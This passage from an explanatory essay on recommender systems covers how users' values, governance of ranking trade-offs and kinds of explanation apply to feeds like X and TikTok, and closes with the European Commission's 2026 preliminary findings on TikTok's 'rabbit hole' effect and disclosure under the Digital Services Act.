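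The score exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. If two people each see a slight sign of one value in a post, but not the same value, their score is about −0.06 even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. If neither sees any values, the calculation leaves the pair out, although they agree completely. People disagreed most about humility, caring and dependability, and least about personal security. They rarely saw personal security, though, which makes agreement easier.

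Software could learn these differences. Agreement between the language model GPT-4o's ratings and those of individual raters was 0.165. It rose to 0.294 after the model was trained on posts that people had rated similarly, and to 0.334 when each person's answers to 25 questions were added. A newer model might better predict what Ana sees in a post, but someone would still have to decide whether her view or Ben's should count.

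Whose values should count may depend on what they are used for. If Ana asks for more caring posts, the software should go by what she considers caring. If the company demotes authors for posts that lack respect, it needs one standard for everyone, and some people will think that standard wrong.

### What small samples can show

Twenty interviews are too few to measure how common an opinion is. If 10 of 20 randomly chosen users disliked something, the true share among all users could be from about 28% to 72%. The Chinese sample was also not random. Its users were all between 20 and 40, and its practitioners all worked on one platform. The archive project included few people without expert knowledge.

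Interviewers can reply that they are looking for the kinds of concern that exist, which takes fewer people. If a share p of users has a concern, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen interviewees has it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a company interviews 20 randomly chosen users, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them has a concern that affects one user in ten, but only an 18% chance for a concern that affects one in a hundred. The company can then use a large survey to find out how common each concern is. To learn about rare but serious harms, it has to look for the people affected, such as users who are trying to give up gambling.

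### Abstract values and real choices

People can say they value both privacy and good recommendations until they have to trade some of one for the other. Interviewers can reduce this problem by asking about particular cases. Some users in the Chinese study accepted a platform using their past orders but objected to companies sharing data. Asking "Do you value privacy?" would have missed this distinction. The archive researchers helped bring out disagreements by reading out provocative statements, such as that nobody needs to understand a recommendation if it is relevant.

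Experience can change even a specific answer. In the Netflix experiment, most participants did not say they liked autoplay, yet about half of those who had turned it off planned to turn it back on. Designers therefore need to ask again after people have used the resulting design. People may also answer strategically. Stray and colleagues note that creators have a reason to claim that their work is relevant to as many users as possible.

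### Who would settle the trade-offs

A company can hold all these discussions and still do what it had already planned. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) classifies forms of participation by how much power they give people. In what it calls co-design, the people affected can decide matters such as the system's objectives and the principles for evaluating it. In full co-production, they are equal partners at every stage. By that standard, the users in the Chinese study were only sources of information. The archive's experts shaped the proposed measures, but the study gave the experts no power to make the site adopt them.

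Consulting people without giving them power over the decision can still be useful, because it may reveal a problem that engineers are glad to fix. But it is a poor justification for a decision that harms some of the people consulted, because they had no way to refuse. Giving them votes would not remove every value judgement. As Stray and colleagues note, somebody still has to decide what people vote on, whose votes count and which rights a majority cannot override.

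Stray and colleagues describe one project that gave the people affected more influence. It matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks, and representatives of the groups involved helped define the ranking formula. This is easier when the groups are few and easy to identify than on a platform with a billion users. They also mention juries of users and citizens' assemblies, but say there is no widely agreed process for settling trade-offs among everyone a recommender affects.

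For now, the organisation that runs a recommender makes the final decisions, except where a law or contract limits it. The Flemish contract is one possible model for dividing that authority. An elected government sets a broad public aim, and the broadcaster decides how to pursue it. If the government also chose which programmes to promote, it would threaten the broadcaster's independence.

On a commercial platform, users have the best claim to decide matters that mainly affect their own feeds, such as how much gossip they see, but a weaker claim to decide how much exposure a small shop gets or how to protect someone without an account from a false rumour. A panel that included shopkeepers and non-users would have a better claim to decide those matters than managers alone, but only if the company had promised in advance to follow the panel's decisions or publish its reasons for refusing. The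 panel would also need direct access to the company's test results, because managers could steer its decisions by choosing which results to show.

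## What kinds of explanation account for a deployed system's conduct

A panel of users and shopkeepers would need to know why a feed shows what it does before they could sensibly change it. But "why" can mean several things. Suppose Ana finds the political provocation at the top of her feed on X and asks for the reason. An engineer could reply that she often answers the author's posts. He could also say that X's formula rewards replies, that managers kept the formula because it did well in tests, or that authors have learned to write posts that draw replies. All of these could be true, but they answer different questions:

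| Question | What counts as an answer | Useful evidence | A "what if" question to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did this person get this item? | Facts about the person and the item that changed its place | The person's records, and reruns of the ranking with some records removed | Would the post have ranked lower if Ana had never replied to its author? |
| Why does the system favour this kind of item? | Something in the data, model or formula that raises such items for many people | Code, weights and audits | Would such posts rank lower if replies had a smaller weight? |
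| Why did the company build it this way and keep it? | The aims, test results and limits that people there acted on | Internal documents, launch records and interviews | Would managers have kept the weight if it had reduced visits? |
| Why does the effect arise across a population? | The way rankings, users and authors affect one another | Long experiments, comparisons between platforms, and models | Would authors write fewer provocations if these stopped ranking well? |

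The "what if" questions matter because two true explanations can point to different remedies. Under X's August weights, the provocation scored 0.12 and the holiday photograph 0.10. The photograph would have come first if Ana's chance of replying to the provocation had been below 1.6% instead of 2%, and she can lower that chance by replying less often. It would also have come first if the weight on a reply had been below 3 instead of 5, a change only X can make.

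Good evidence on one question may not settle the others. Facebook's leaked weights, for example, don't establish the company's motives or the effects on users.

### Six ways to explain a prediction

Kasirzadeh distinguishes six kinds of explanation for a prediction, using the hiring program that rejected Nora. Three of them refer to features, the measured facts about Nora that the program received. The other three refer to choices that people made when they designed the program. The last column applies each kind to Ana's feed, with invented details:

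| Kind | Nora's rejection | The provocation in Ana's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlational | The time she spent in earlier jobs is associated with how long the program expects her to stay | People who follow this author tend to reply to him |
| Causal | Her ethnicity lowered her predicted performance | Her three replies to him last week raised the prediction |
| Example-based | Aron had a very similar CV but longer service, and he got the job | Ben has a similar history but never replied to the author, and he saw the photograph first |
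| Mathematical | The designers told the program to favour people who are unlikely to quit | The formula adds up predictions and gives a reply ten times the weight of a like |
| Representational | No feature records that she has overcome great hardship | No field records that she wants fewer arguments |
| Training data | The program learned only from applicants under 24 | The model learned from a period just before an election |

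Mathematical explanations may seem odd because they need not mention a cause. Kasirzadeh gives the example of a mother who cannot share 23 stones equally among three children. She fails because 23 is not divisible by 3, not because of any physical obstacle. Similarly, once the predictions and weights are fixed, the provocation ranks above the photograph by arithmetic alone.

Most research on explaining AI has concentrated on features. Kasirzadeh argues that this leaves out too much, because somebody has to choose the features, the past cases and the goal before a program can find a pattern in a person's features. She treats the six kinds of explanation as complementary but doesn't require all of them in every case, and a program that sorts dog pictures by breed for fun needs hardly any.

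Each kind of explanation also depends on somebody's judgement. In an example-based explanation, the choice of example can change the apparent reason. If the engineer compares Ana with Ben, the reason seems to be her replies, but it may seem to be her country if he compares her with a user who replied just as often but lives abroad. Kasirzadeh warns that a company could use such comparisons to hide more important factors, for instance by telling a rejected credit card applicant that he would have succeeded with John's age and salary.

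### What a recommender adds

Kasirzadeh's example ends with a recommendation about one applicant. A feed involves thousands of predictions, and much of what shapes the feed happens before or after the system makes them.

The launch decision also helps explain a deployed system's conduct. Facebook chose a milder demotion of "bad for the world" posts because a stronger one had reduced visits. A complete list of the released model's features, equations and training examples would not include this reason.

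A full explanation of what a recommender system shows someone also has to include the design of its interface. An engineer could correctly explain why a user named Ana gets videos of street fights by pointing to her records from the swipe feed. But if Ana had chosen videos from a page of titles, her records would have shown a preference for cookery.

Feedback is also much stronger in a feed. A company that hires by algorithm learns slowly, and only from how the people it hired perform, while a feed can respond to Ana's behaviour many times in one evening. Creators respond too. Nora might rewrite her CV to suit the hiring program, but a creator who learns what spreads can change what thousands of strangers see.

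One could stretch Kasirzadeh's categories to cover interfaces and feedback, since both help produce the training data. Launch decisions are harder to fit, because explaining them requires knowing people's reasons, which are not facts about the data or the mathematics. The six kinds are therefore most useful for explaining why a person got an item and why a system favours a type of item. They are much less useful for explaining why a company kept a design or why its effects spread through a population.

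### Local and global explanation

A local explanation gives the reason one user saw one item, while a global explanation describes what the system tends to favour across users or items. Many apps offer local explanations, such as "because you watched" followed by a title. Varasteh and Burke (2026), in *Why didn't more people see it?*, note that many local explanations describe the item's content whether or not the recommender used it, because these descriptions are easier to understand and more persuasive. The food-ordering platform that explained its suggestions with words like "delicious" may have been doing this.

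Local explanations are also little use to creators. If a singer asks why hardly anyone has come across her song, she does not want a separate answer for each of 24,000 listeners. Varasteh and Burke propose to explain a song's exposure instead:

exposure of item i = users who have i in their top ten recommendations / all users

If 120 of the 24,000 listeners have her song in their top ten, its exposure is 0.5%. The researchers trained a second model, called a surrogate, to predict each item's exposure from a few facts about it. These included its overall popularity, how many of a user's ten most similar users had already chosen it, and how many related items the user had chosen. They tested this on three recommenders, using records of films from MovieLens and songs from Last.fm. The surrogate accounted for 83% to 93% of the variation in exposure. The table shows which facts mattered most,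 with their share of the total importance:

| Recommender | Films | Songs |
|---|---|---|
| NCF, a neural network | Choices of similar users (0.8) | Choices of similar users (0.4) and related items (0.4) |
| VAE, which models users' whole histories | Choices of similar users (0.7) | Popularity (0.5) |
| BPR, which learns to order pairs of items | Popularity (0.5) | Popularity (0.7) |

A singer would therefore need a different answer on each service, even if all three had the same listeners and songs. The song qualities the researchers tested, such as energy and whether it had vocals, made almost no difference.

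The surrogate's accuracy is probably overstated. Varasteh and Burke calculated several of the facts only from users who had the item in their top ten, and set them to zero if there were no such users. A zero therefore reveals that the item had no exposure. They reply that they want to describe items among the people who received them, and that some facts calculated this way contributed nothing. But a fact would also contribute nothing if it repeated information the model already had. The results for popularity are more convincing, because they calculated popularity from all users' records.

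Varasteh and Burke call their method descriptive, so it does not show what would happen if more people played the song. To find out, an engineer could add plays to the records, retrain the recommender and count again.

### Explanations that mislead

A company can give an explanation that sounds good and still leave people worse informed. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, list seven faults and illustrate them with credit scoring. Here are invented equivalents for a feed:

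| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The app cites the accounts Ana follows, which the model never used |
| Irrelevant | It lists every input, though most had no effect on this post |
| Unstable | It gives different reasons when she asks twice about the same post |
| Incoherent | It shows her a chart of numbers that only an engineer could read |
| Revealing | It mentions her illness while a colleague is looking at her screen |
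| Unnecessary | It gives a hundred factors when one would have been enough |
| Cherry-picked | It says the post is popular nearby and omits that the author paid for a boost |

Cherry-picking is the hardest to detect, because everything the company says may be true. Martens and colleagues point out that one prediction usually has several satisfactory explanations, so a company can choose the one that suits it. They imagine a carmaker that blames the road and the other driver for a crash but does not mention that its self-driving car braked late.

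People may also mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world. Martens and colleagues distinguish asking why a system refused someone credit from asking why that person is a bad risk. Likewise, "you watch videos like this to the end" may explain why the software recommended a video to Ana, but not why she watches them. She might be lonely, or she might fall asleep with the phone on.

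### What European law requires platforms to disclose

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to describe the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. The description must include the criteria that matter most in deciding what a person sees, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options for changing the parameters. If a platform offers several versions of a feed, users must be able to switch between them easily from the feed itself.

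A video service might try to comply by posting a notice like this invented one: "We choose videos mainly by what you watch, like and share. Viewing time counts for more than likes because it is a better sign of your interests." The notice partly explains what the system favours. Ana may learn from it that lingering over a video affects her feed.

But the notice would be equally true whether viewing time counted for twice as much as a like or fifty times as much. It is the same for every user, so it cannot explain why Ana got a particular video. It gives the company's stated reason for favouring viewing time but omits the test results and the alternatives managers rejected. It describes how the service chooses a video but not what happens to a user's feed after a month of such choices.

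The law requires more of very large platforms. Their risk assessments must cover the design of their recommenders, and they must publish reports on the risks and what they are doing about them. They must also explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms when regulators ask, so the European Commission can get explanations that Ana cannot.

### The Commission's findings on TikTok

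On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's For You feed breaches the Digital Services Act. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more the feed recommends similar content. The Commission believes this can damage mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults, when the content concerns themes such as sadness, isolation or body image. These findings concern the recommender itself, whereas its February findings dealt with addictive features such as endless scrolling.

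The Commission found that TikTok had neither assessed this risk properly nor taken effective measures against it. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that pressing "not interested" may not be enough, because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly.

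TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can now examine the Commission's file and reply before any final decision.

A small invented example shows how such a rabbit hole could form. Suppose that 10% of the videos in Ana's first batch are sad, and that she watches each sad video for 20 seconds and each of the others for 10. The feed then gives each theme a share of the next batch equal to its share of her viewing time:

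| Batch | Share of sad videos |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 6 | 78% |

The ratio of sad videos to others doubles with each batch. If pressing "not interested" halves that ratio once, it undoes only one batch. Refreshing the feed returns Ana to 10%, but if she watches as before, she will be back at 78% five batches later. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports similar complaints from Commission officials, who said that refreshing helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. The example leaves out TikTok's measures against repetition and assumes that Ana never gets bored.

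### Four questions about one feed

A local explanation accounts for a single recommendation. For example, TikTok showed Ana a sad video because she had watched similar ones for longer. TikTok could test this explanation by removing those videos from her history and running the ranking again. But the same explanation would be true of every sad video in a row of a hundred, and each explanation would look harmless by itself. A Commission official described chains of "hundreds or even thousands" of similar videos. A local explanation misses that accumulation unless it includes a count of the similar videos that came before.

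Outsiders can investigate why a feed favours more of the same without seeing the model, by varying what an account watches and recording how its recommendations change. Officials examining TikTok told journalists that they had studied roughly 20,000 videos, that specialists in mental health and in the design of such systems had helped them, and that they had not needed "access to the exact algorithm". They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes two earlier Amnesty International studies, which documented how the feed can draw children who engage with videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Like tests with automated accounts on YouTube, these findings do not show how many people follow that path.

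Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines TikTok's risk report for 2025. In that report, the company says its remedy is "dispersion" models, which avoid recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes, but it does not say how much repetition they allow. A company could use the term for a cap of either 20% or 70%. In the invented example, the 20% cap would stop the growth after the second batch, while the 70% cap would do nothing until the sixth.

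Isola also found that TikTok supported its estimate of the remaining risk with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules. Dispersion applies to videos that do not break the rules, so those figures cannot show whether it works. A better measure would be how many similar videos users see in a row with and without dispersion.

The Commission's proposal to stop using viewing time raises the further question of what Ana's feed would show if it used only likes. Sad videos would stay at 10% of her feed if she liked them as often as other videos. But an unhappy person may also like sad videos more often, and then their share would still grow. TikTok would also have less information about people who seldom press anything. An A/B test could measure both effects.

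**Why did TikTok build the feed this way and keep it?** One official told journalists that the investigation was addressing a business model built mainly on engagement. That is how the people bringing the case interpret it, and internal documents are better evidence. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, describes TikTok's review of the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. In his last two weeks he viewed more than 7,500 videos, 73% of them about sadness or personal struggles. TikTok had already changed its algorithm to prevent such repetition, but he was in a control group that did not get the change. TikTok concluded that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design". Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, reports that the group consisted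 of 15 million Americans, a tenth of the app's US users, and that TikTok wanted to measure engagement.

The review shows that people at TikTok knew about the repetition, had a measure against it and chose to withhold it from some users, but it does not establish that the feed caused his death. Companies routinely keep such holdout groups, so the choice does not prove that TikTok would have dropped the measure if it had reduced engagement. Records of what managers planned to do with the result would be better evidence of that. According to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026), a New York lawsuit alleges that TikTok also gave some children safety features that did nothing, in experiments that measured engagement and advertising revenue. TikTok disputes the allegations.

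The effect across a population depends on how many people linger over diet videos, how the feed responds and what creators then make. Officials mentioned trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". A creator whose diet video spreads has a reason to make another, and viewers who never searched for diets may start to see these videos.

TikTok could use its control group to measure how much dispersion reduced repetition, but not how creators responded, because both groups watched the same creators. A change in the law might give researchers a better comparison. Martin reports that the Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. If it passes, researchers could check whether creators who work in European languages begin to make fewer such videos than creators elsewhere.

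The number of sad videos people see does not show how much harm the videos do. An average can hide serious harm to a few people, so researchers would have to follow vulnerable users separately. The most informative experiment would be to deliberately show those users more sad videos, which would be unethical.

### Explanation and justification

Complete answers to all four questions would still not settle whether TikTok's design is acceptable. Kasirzadeh imagines that the hiring program rejected Nora because she is a woman. That explanation could be true and easy to understand, and Nora would still be right not to accept it as a good reason. Similarly, saying that the feed shows what people watch longest explains the rabbit hole but does not justify it.

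Judging the design requires weighing different people's interests. A widower may find comfort in a long series of videos about grief, while the same series could worsen a teenager's depression. A strict cap would help the teenager but frustrate the widower. TikTok could let adults choose the cap and set a strict one for children, but it would still need a default for adults who never choose.

Defending a cap still requires an explanation of what it does. The motives behind it matter less here, because dispersion would protect the teenager just as well if TikTok had introduced it only to please advertisers.

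### Effects without a single author

In the example with six batches, nobody wrote a rule favouring sad videos. Engineers chose viewing time as the measure for every theme, Ana lingered over some videos, and creators supplied more like them. A company might conclude that nobody is responsible for the result.

A system's conduct can be explained by decisions to keep a design as well as decisions to build it. TikTok's engineers may not have foreseen the rabbit hole when they built the feed, but the company acknowledged in its risk report for 2025 that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" could harm users. From then on, leaving the mechanism in place was also a decision. The Digital Services Act does not require regulators to identify who created a risk. A platform has to assess and reduce a serious risk even if it comes partly from how people use the platform.

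Users and creators contribute to the effect, but they have much less power over it than TikTok, which can change the rule for everyone at once. If Ana stops watching or a creator switches topics, the feed will still affect others in the same way.

### Disclosure and gaming

Companies often object that people will exploit whatever they disclose. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit card company that explains why it flagged certain payments. Fraudsters who learn that round sums attract attention can avoid them. Similarly, people who post on X and know how many points a copied link earns could ask their followers to copy links.

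The danger of publishing a ranking's weights depends on how easily people can fake the actions they reward. Copying a link takes a second, but getting thousands of strangers to return next week because they enjoyed a post is much harder. If publishing a weight would ruin a ranking, that is partly a reason to rely less on the action it rewards. Secrecy also gives limited protection. Misleading thumbnails spread on YouTube when it ranked videos by clicks, although it had not published its formula. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that publication could raise quality.

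Regulators have the same problem. Commission officials said they had to keep their specific testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them. This is a good reason not to publish a list of test accounts, but the secrecy also means that independent researchers cannot easily check the tests, while TikTok can at least examine the documents in the file. The Commission could make checking easier by publishing old test methods once it has replaced them.

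A company can also disclose different things to different people. It could give exact spam-detection thresholds only to regulators and approved researchers, since spammers would gain most from them. It could still tell the public what the feed rewards and how often it shows people long runs of similar videos, both of which people can understand without knowing the thresholds.

### True answers that do not help

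A singer who learns that few similar listeners have played her song can do little about it. Varasteh and Burke accept that creators cannot change most of the factors they found, though the platform can. They still think the explanation is worth having, because it replaces guesswork and shows the singer that low exposure need not mean a bad song. That is a benefit, but if the platform explains this and changes nothing, her song gets no more exposure than before.

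Some explanations are not worth producing. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a credit card company explains to customers why each of 100 million daily payments was not suspicious, although the customers never asked. At one cent per explanation, this would cost a million dollars a day.

Whether an explanation is good depends on who wants it and why. An engineer looking for a fault may want every feature and weight. A regulator needs to know how often a pattern occurs and which change would reduce it. If Ana is watching one sad video after another on TikTok, the app could usefully tell her that 40 of her last 50 videos were about sadness, that it recommended them mainly because of her viewing time, and that she can press a button to see fewer. TikTok would then have to make sure that the button still worked a week later. A list of features would not help her, and "because you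 watched similar videos" would only repeat what she knows.
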